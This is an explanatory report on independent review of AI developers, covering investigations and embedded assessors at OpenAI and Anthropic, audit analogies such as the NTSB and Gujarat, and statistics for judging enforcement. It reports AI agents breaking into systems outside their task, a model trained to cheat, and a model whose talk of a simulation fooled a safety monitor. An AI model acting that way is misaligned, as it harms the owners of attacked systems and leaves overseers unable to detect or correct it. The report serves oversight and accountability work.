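The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), has the cleanest redaction statement but the weakest evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their work "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic had little reason to redact a review of its own risk report.

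For the November report, METR saw far more evidence but could publish far less. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgment, because they cannot check its reasoning against the evidence.

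METR's conclusions differed in part from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company's right to redact evidence is therefore less dangerous than a right to change conclusions, provided that the evaluators are allowed to tell readers that evidence was redacted.

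### Whether the investigation of OpenAI was independent

Critics of the August report argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the result. It could also tell the public that outside experts had investigated, and decline to invite METR or Redwood next time.

The authors concede part of this. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and they write that such concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

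The investigators argue that accepting the terms let outsiders in early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI had no evident legal duty to admit them. It shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, let its researchers answer questions during a very busy period, and provided more data when asked. If the investigators had insisted on full control, OpenAI might have refused, and the public would probably know much less about what the agents did.

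Both sides are largely right, because they are judging different things. The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control for the report to count as an independent verdict on the company. But the report is strong evidence about the agents, since the investigators measured how much of the activity they had seen and published results that OpenAI probably disliked.

The authors' concern about future access gave them a reason to soften criticism and none to exaggerate it, so readers can rely more on the unflattering findings than on the reassuring ones. The problem with the AI analysts also supports this reading, because they were more likely to miss deception than to invent it.

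### METR's agreement with Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would also investigate the four break-ins by Claude models. The announced terms are considerably better than those at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks, or about 40 working days, compared with six days at OpenAI. METR is allowed to look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could test whether the incidents belong to a broader pattern.

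The terms also allow Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. This permission would be valuable even if every employee were eager to help, because people who are unsure what they may say tend to say less. Written permission specifying what Tomek Korbak could share with METR, and through which channels, would have made it much easier to tell who was right in the dispute over whether OpenAI fired him for how he communicated with METR.

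The eight weeks can be extended only if both sides agree, so Anthropic could refuse an extension, although it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. It would also help to know whether Anthropic can redact the report, whether METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so, and whether the scope includes Anthropic's repairs as well as Claude's behaviour.

METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early December. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, September 9, they ended on November 4. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* does not mention the Anthropic break-ins in its list of assessments, but this proves little because the list also omits the finished OpenAI investigation. The October and November reports on Anthropic came from other projects. The investigation is also separate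 from the employee-like access that Anthropic began giving a METR team in October for wider risk assessments, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes.

The delay is not yet suspicious, because METR may have needed more time and a rushed report could repeat the mistakes in Anthropic's July account. But until METR publishes something, the agreement is evidence only that Anthropic was willing to let outsiders investigate. A customer could reasonably ask Anthropic whether the two sides extended the agreement and when they expect to publish.

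### How the National Transportation Safety Board does it

Some critics want the law to require more powerful investigations after serious AI incidents, and often cite the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). This US agency investigates air crashes and other major transport accidents, and does not need the company's consent. It can inspect wreckage, equipment and records, and subpoena documents and witnesses. It is also separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the airline.

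The NTSB still needs the company's expertise, since few people understand an aircraft as well as those who built it. It therefore lets manufacturers, airlines and unions take part as "parties". These parties provide technical staff who help establish the facts, but may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose conclusions, but the agency's staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause.

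The Alaska Airlines door plug investigation shows how these rules work when the investigator and the company are in conflict. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators concluded that four bolts were missing and asked Boeing for its records of the work on the panel, but Boeing could not find any. In March, the NTSB's chair told the Senate that Boeing had still not provided the names of the workers on the relevant team, and Boeing supplied them soon afterwards. In June, a Boeing executive gave reporters information about the investigation without permission. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering, and Boeing had no power to withhold its own information in return.

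In their final findings in June 2025, the investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The METR and Redwood agreement ruled out any comparable finding about OpenAI's management.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | OpenAI's consent | Anthropic's consent | Federal law |
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable | Usually one to two years |
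| Scope | Seven agreed questions | The four break-ins, with access to other transcripts | Whatever the NTSB considers relevant |
| Control of the text | The authors, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Unclear | The NTSB |
| Follow-up on repairs | None | Unclear | Public record of responses to recommendations |

The NTSB also publishes much of its evidence, including interviews and technical reports, so other experts can dispute its reasoning. A company can ask the board to keep trade secrets confidential, but the board decides. To make companies less afraid of cooperating, federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's report as evidence, though they can use much of the factual material behind it.

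The model has weaknesses. In a 2000 study commissioned by the NTSB, the research organization RAND warned that parties facing lawsuits have a conflict of interest. Subpoenas cannot recover a record that nobody made. The NTSB can recommend repairs but cannot order them. It tracks what happens to its recommendations and says publicly when it considers a response unacceptable. No one has arranged as much for OpenAI's remedies.

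It is also slow. A final report that takes 18 months could appear after a developer has replaced the model several times. But the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about 30 days and its conclusions later. METR and Redwood took 28 days from agreement to publication, so their report is perhaps best compared with a preliminary one. Nobody has announced a fuller investigation to follow it.

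A developer could adopt several of these rules by contract without waiting for a law. It could let the investigators choose the questions, limit redactions to trade secrets and security, and have someone outside the company settle disputes over redactions. It could also agree to a second visit six months later to check the fixes. A contract cannot easily replace the subpoena, because a company that stops cooperating may break the agreement and accept the bad publicity.

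### A checklist for reading the report

- Write down what you want to know before you look at the findings, then check whether the investigators were allowed to ask it.
- Compare the dates in scope with other people's timelines. Look especially for earlier warnings and for damage that continued after the end date.
- Find out who selected the records and by what method. A good report estimates how much is missing.
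- Check whether the investigators could use the model involved. If they could not, treat its written reasoning as testimony that nobody has cross-examined.
- See whom they interviewed. Did anyone who made the disputed decisions take part, and did staff have written permission to speak freely?
- Look for money, free computing and the prospect of future access, and ask what the investigators would lose by annoying the company.
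- Separate the right to correct errors from the rights to redact, to change emphasis and to veto publication. The investigators should be able to disclose each time the company uses any of the last three.
- Read the redaction statement word by word. "No important redactions" and "no important redactions except where noted" are different claims.
- When the report says that investigators found no sign of something, ask how they searched and whether the same search caught known cases.
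- Check whether the investigators verified the company's own report or merely published alongside it.
- Look for a date on which somebody outside the company will return to see whether it made the repairs. If there is none, ask the company for one.

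## Choosing, paying and checking a standing outside reviewer

METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI began with a known incident and ended when they published. A standing reviewer returns on a schedule, so it can check whether last year's repairs still work and look for violations in months when the company reported none. Staff may also be more careful if they expect a review. Homewood and colleagues, who proposed regular reviews for AI developers in 2025, cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

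But a reviewer who comes every year has more to lose by writing a harsh report than the August investigators did, and even they worried that they might not be invited back if they wrote one. How far an outsider can trust the review therefore depends on who selects the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see, who can edit the report and whether anyone checks the reviewer's own work.

### Three sizes of compliance review

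A compliance review is an outside check of whether a company follows its safety framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews before Homewood and colleagues published their proposal. The proposal includes three versions of the review.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant risks |
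| Evidence | Policies and organization charts | Also internal reports, system documents and staff interviews | Also operational records, monitoring systems and code |
| Method | Apply the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of controls | Turn it into a detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company is not complying | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
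| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The method matters because many promises in a safety framework are too general to check. For example, a developer might promise that filters will stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A reviewer could turn this into three controls: the filters run on every route to the model, no one person can switch them off, and a named person gets an alert if the filters stop. The reviewer can then test each control against the logs.

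Anthropic's filters were missing from its contractor platforms for almost a year. A reviewer who read only its policies would probably have missed this, but one who had a list of every route to the model and a sample of traffic from each would have had a good chance of noticing.

A developer that chose the minimalist version throughout could announce that a famous accounting firm had reviewed its compliance, without saying whether it had passed. The public would learn little more from this than from being told that compliance was "handled internally". The minimalist version may still be a useful first step for a company that would otherwise do nothing, but a customer who hears of a review should ask which version it was.

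Reviews take up managers' time, staff may censor themselves in interviews, and a reviewer with sensitive files is another target for thieves. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Homewood and colleagues suggest measures such as supervised reading rooms and a log of every file the reviewer opens. A developer worried about security can therefore require reviewers to work on the developer's machines, so it has less reason to refuse them access altogether.

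### Stating how much the review could have missed

A company could describe a review as independent whether the reviewer had full access or saw only a file the company assembled. A favourable review is much stronger evidence that the company enforced its rule if the reviewer had full access. Under the invented rates used earlier, it multiplies the odds of enforcement by 20 with full access and by 1.6 with only the company's file.

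*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state which of four AI Assurance Levels their work reached. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. The paper treats this level as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.

The most advanced developers should soon move to the second level, where auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that mattered to the result.

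The audit would be broader than a compliance review. The auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against the law and industry best practice, so a company could not pass merely by following a weak framework. The audit would cover models used only inside the company, information security and how managers make safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A finding may become misleading within days if the company changes the model or the software around it, so the auditor should state the conditions under which it holds. For example, an approval of Grok's prompt on May 13, 2025 would have been out of date by the next morning. They propose combining occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after serious incidents and automated monitoring of the live product.

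To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", which AI evaluators currently lack. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for poor work.

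The proposal's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organizations that OpenAI later chose as assessors. Their experience is useful, but their employers would gain work if frontier AI auditing became standard. The case for a body that can take away an auditor's accreditation is more persuasive because that body would constrain some of these employers.

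### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which makes it about the closest thing the industry has to a standing reviewer. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR reads the argument, asks for more evidence and publishes its criticisms.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, and earlier evidence on what the model could do. METR interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which the conclusion depended. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Every standing reviewer should ask this, because a company is unlikely to volunteer the answer. METR could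 not publish Anthropic's responses to the list of assumptions, so readers can see only what METR asked Anthropic to confirm.

METR's draft review contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published review contained three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the original 23. This is good evidence that the review improved Anthropic's report. But readers who see only the final documents may think the company's original argument was better than it was.

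METR handled this better in 2026, when it published separate reviews of two versions of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, the one it received on February 11 and the revision of March 3. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the February review because it covers the report as METR first received it. Outsiders can compare the two reviews to see what the company changed under questioning.

The terms for redactions were also fairly clear. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that METR saw all five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

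Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers led METR to drop an objection or call it less serious. METR marked where this happened but did not assess whether Anthropic should have published those answers, so readers sometimes have to accept that an objection was resolved without knowing why.

A reviewer who does repeated reviews doesn't have to start again each time. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which was about another of Anthropic's reports, METR reused the withheld passages and private answers from its previous review. Keeping a company's earlier answers would also make it harder for the company to change its story.

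In these reviews, METR judged whether Anthropic had argued well that the risk was low, mostly using evidence that Anthropic chose to present. They were not compliance reviews, so they don't give an investor proof that Anthropic punished a violation or followed every step of its safety framework. METR itself wrote in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything".

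METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026 came somewhat closer to the audits that Brundage and colleagues want. METR assessed companies instead of individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release something. Each participant gave METR access to its best internal model and information about how the company used and monitored AI. But METR needed the participants' approval to disclose any private information.

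### What the developers promised in September

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer, with access to its staff and internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing them in the leading AI companies, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

Altman promised on September 12 that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence seems to require less. As Anthropic describes it, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without giving them a desk, a login or permission to talk to staff.

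Anthropic began to carry out its promise on October 15. It gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks.

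METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. This right is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that protects the company's reputation.

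These terms may not apply to everything METR publishes about Anthropic. For its November report on AI research at Anthropic, METR accepted a much broader right to redact. Readers should therefore check the terms of each report, even when the same reviewer is reporting on the same company.

Anthropic does not pay METR for the embedded work. IT之家 reports that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive financially without any one developer's cooperation, but it would lose the access that much of its work depends on.

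IT之家 describes critics who worry about conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation. The comparison with banking supports them. Banks cannot dismiss their examiners, and the regulator that employs the examiners can order a bank to change. Anthropic chose METR and has not given it the power to order changes.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture is the hardest of these to call independent, because in December 2025 it announced a large partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is big enough not to depend on that income, but the staff who review Anthropic should have no part in the partnership, and the company should say whether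 they do.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have quite different jobs, as their announcements and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show.

| Assessor | Agreed work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Whether models try to subvert safeguards in training, tests and internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice | Restrictions on talking to staff and publishing what they say |
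| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, though METR sets the priorities within it |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

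These projects mostly cover how models behave and how OpenAI tests and monitors them. None covers whether OpenAI disciplines staff fairly or follows its safety framework as a whole. Apollo's work on internal use may come closest to checking enforcement, because it could uncover violations by models that OpenAI had missed or left out of its incident reports.

**Scope and time.** Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Outsiders may learn more about OpenAI's openness from that list than from anything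 else in Transluce's report.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, though assessors can ask to speak to more people (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The rule protects trade secrets, but it would deter the employees an outsider most wants the assessors to meet. Someone who thinks a manager covered up a violation is unlikely to tell Apollo if OpenAI will hear about the conversation first.

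Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule sensibly guards against publishing gossip. But if an engineer had told Apollo about the June 27 decision to let the ExploitGym run continue, and Apollo had no records to prove it, Apollo would have needed OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Outsiders should look for such refusals, and should treat an attested statement as the company's own word.

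**Disputes.** Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This process is better than leaving disputes to the managers under review, but nobody outside OpenAI can overrule the company.

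**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable, but it could keep out a known critic, so Transluce should say whether OpenAI rejected anyone. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A short cooling-off period would do little to stop an assessor from hoping for a job at OpenAI.

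Goodfire's position is more awkward because a possible buyer is a poor choice of client for an independent reviewer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Since the work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, outsiders should probably count it as technical help.

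Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Transluce has editorial control over its report and can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

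The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. Under terms like these, Transluce could have told the board committee about a dangerous tendency in that model, but its public report could have covered only GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI has probably kept the promise it made in the Accord, but so far it has not kept Altman's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants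 to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That expectation has some support, since OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz also thinks the programme falls short of the pledge, but he welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the assessors are credible.

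Other critics object to any reliance on voluntary programmes. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Embedded assessors make that danger easier to see if they can report what they asked for and did not get, but the danger remains while the company decides who comes in and for how long.

### What happened in Gujarat when companies stopped choosing their auditors

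The best evidence on who should select and pay a reviewer comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state requires factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit, and factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

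The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. They changed several things for the selected plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not withhold payment for a bad result.
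- Engineers returned to a random 20% of the places the auditors had measured and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The old system had almost completely failed. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which would be very unlikely if the measurements were honest.

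A passing audit was weak evidence that a plant met the limit. Of every 100 plants, 41 met the limit and 93 passed. Even if all 41 were among those that passed, only 44% of the passes were deserved. An outsider who knew nothing else about a plant should have been 41% confident that it met the limit before reading a favourable audit, and at most 44% confident afterwards.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. If false passes for particulates had fallen by the same proportion, a pass would have been correct roughly 80% of the time. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

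Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had changed the rules, but continued to give false readings at the other plants. This suggests that a reviewer's good reputation is less reassuring than most people assume, because the same people behaved differently under different incentives.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together at the same plants, so it cannot show which change had the largest effect. It is therefore uncertain how much Anthropic and OpenAI gain by removing payment alone. Both companies still choose their assessors, and nobody independently repeats the assessors' work.

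Repeat checks might be the easiest part to copy. If somebody rechecks 20% of an auditor's readings at random, an auditor who falsifies *k* of them escapes with probability:

0.8^k

For ten false readings, this is about 11%. A developer has only a few reviews a year, so rechecking one review in five would be a weak deterrent. Rechecking part of every review would be better. A second evaluator could read a random sample of the same transcripts, or repeat some interviews, and publish how often it disagreed with the first.

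Random assignment would be harder because Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, while perhaps a handful of organizations can assess a frontier model, and their skills differ. A government office or an industry body could still keep a list of qualified reviewers, let each developer reject one for stated security reasons, and pick at random from the rest. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, so that smaller reviewers could afford the work and no developer could cut off a reviewer's funding after a critical report.

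Auditing AI developers differs from auditing plants in Gujarat in two other ways. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a company disciplined someone fairly. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, whereas more truthful audits of AI developers might not change their behaviour much if nobody can act on the results.

### How Facebook passed its privacy assessments

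Facebook's case shows that a regulator can require regular reviews and still learn very little from them. In 2012, Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The consent order required it to maintain a privacy programme and have it independently assessed every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for its work.

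During this period, the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Most had never taken the quiz, but Facebook then let apps collect information about a user's friends. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The Guardian reported on the arrangement in December 2015, and Facebook told those involved to delete the data.

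PwC's next assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017, a period in which Facebook learned of the violation and responded to it. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. The affair became a worldwide scandal in March 2018, and a heavily redacted version of the assessment became public the following month. Readers could not tell from it whether PwC had known about Cambridge Analytica.

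PwC could reach this conclusion because it had agreed to test whether Facebook's privacy controls operated as Facebook described them. Such a test can show that a company operates the controls it chose without showing that those controls protect anyone. Facebook had rules for outside developers, but according to the FTC it did not screen developers before giving them data and enforced the rules inconsistently. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy 'Audits' under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray pointed out that assessments like PwC's could rest largely on what the company's management asserted, and that people wrongly took them for audits.

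A minimalist compliance review of an AI developer would have much the same weakness. An accounting firm could truthfully find that the company had a policy on unapproved internet access and a committee that met to discuss it, even while the company's AI agents were posting on a German wiki without approval.

In 2019, the FTC changed the rules in a new settlement with Facebook that included a $5 billion penalty. Assessors now have to gather and test evidence themselves and may not rely mainly on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead them, and the FTC can approve and remove them. The changes seem to have made a substantial difference. In 2023, the FTC said the new assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of the company, now called Meta, which fought the agency's attempt to impose further restrictions. The company still paid for the review, so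 stricter terms can apparently offset some of the harm caused by a company paying its own reviewer.

### Peer review at US nuclear plants

US nuclear operators review one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the arrangement depends on a regulator and an insurer. The operators founded INPO in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because another accident could have ended the industry. Every US operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it.

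The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who watch people at work for about two weeks instead of just reading their procedures. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and few want their peers to see that their plant is rated lowest.

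Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, also takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets their premiums. Since all the members share the cost of a major accident, each has a financial reason to want strict reviews of the others.

The operator of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, did not act on peer pressure until the regulator shut the plant. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had urged the operator for years to improve, with little success. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control room staff had slept on duty. INPO then told the company's board that management had still not dealt with the causes, and the top executives soon left.

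Peer review can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the government's inspectors had caught it.

AI developers could not easily copy the peer teams. Most electricity companies served their own regions when INPO began, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly for customers and staff, and neither would want the other's engineers reading its training records. Nonprofits such as METR avoid that problem, but they don't share the losses if a developer they have approved causes a disaster.

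INPO's secrecy would also work badly for outsiders checking AI developers. Nuclear staff may speak more freely because INPO keeps its reports confidential, and the public can rely on the regulator's published inspections instead. No regulator inspects AI developers in this way. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators.

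The insurer may be the easiest part to reproduce without a new regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments clarify which AI risks insurers may exclude, require frontier developers to hold explicit insurance cover when they sell to the government, and make audits a condition of some public contracts. An insurer that might have to pay a large claim would have good reason to ask for the unredacted findings that Transluce will give OpenAI's board committee, and could charge more if OpenAI refused.

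## Testing whether the enforcement worked

An outside reviewer with enough access can confirm that a company dismissed somebody, closed an account or changed its code. The reviewer needs different evidence to tell whether violations then became rarer.

### A reminder that wore off

In July, after finding the first three break-ins, Anthropic wrote that Claude would probably have stayed offline if its instructions had clearly listed the systems it was allowed to attack. Adding such a list takes little work, and anyone who can read the instructions can confirm that it is there.

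Anthropic later ran an experiment that shows how such a fix can fall short. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 near points where it had taken harmful actions and inserted a reminder that it must not touch any system outside its task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 55% of the time after one more step of its own work and 40% after three.

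The original run lasted almost 1,900 steps, so for most of it the model would have been acting long after it read any instructions given at the start. Those instructions might still have kept it from starting the attack, but this experiment did not test that. A company that placed the reminder directly before the model's opportunity to break the rules could still truthfully advertise a 90% success rate. When a company reports how well a fix worked, outsiders should ask how much time passed between the fix and the measurement, and what the model or employee did in between.

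### Why a falling count can be bad news

Companies usually count the violations they detect, which depends on two things:

recorded violations = actual violations × share detected

If the recorded number halves, the company may have halved its violations, or its monitors may have become half as good at finding them.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitors show how large the second effect can be. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation would have fooled one of these monitors. That monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it was given the model's written reasoning, but about 50% of the same actions when researchers removed the reasoning. If later models also learned to describe their surroundings as a simulation, this monitor would record fewer violations even if behaviour stayed the same or got worse.

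Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor does not work in every case. When an unreleased research model broke into one company's application, the monitor caught the attack only because the model's reasoning described the harm it had caused. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing.

Better detection raises the number of recorded violations. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to nearly all internal work by AI agents, so its count may rise even if its models behave better. Before comparing two periods, outsiders should ask whether the company changed its monitors, its models or the share of activity it examined.

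### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a company fixes a fault and then sees no repeat in *n* trials. If the true chance of a violation in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − p)^n

If *n* trials turn up no violations, that result rules out, at the usual 95% standard, only violation rates above about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing no violations is about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty trials without a violation are consistent with a rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%.

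When violations are rare, it takes many clean runs to show that enforcement has reduced them. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs. To show that the rate is now lower, the company would need about 70,500 comparable runs without one. A clean record of only 10,000 runs is compatible with a rate seven times as high as before.

The word "comparable" matters most because Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. A year without break-ins would mainly show that the network is closed, and outsiders would learn very little about what Claude would do if somebody left a connection open again.

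The rule also helps with simulated tests. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from 26% to 52%. That margin is about what 50 runs would give. If each production model also had 50 runs, seeing no attacks rules out only attack rates above 6%. Mythos 5 also passed this test, despite its record elsewhere.

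The 3/n formula assumes that the company would notice every violation. If it detects only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × d), so the limit doubles if the company's monitor catches half of all violations.

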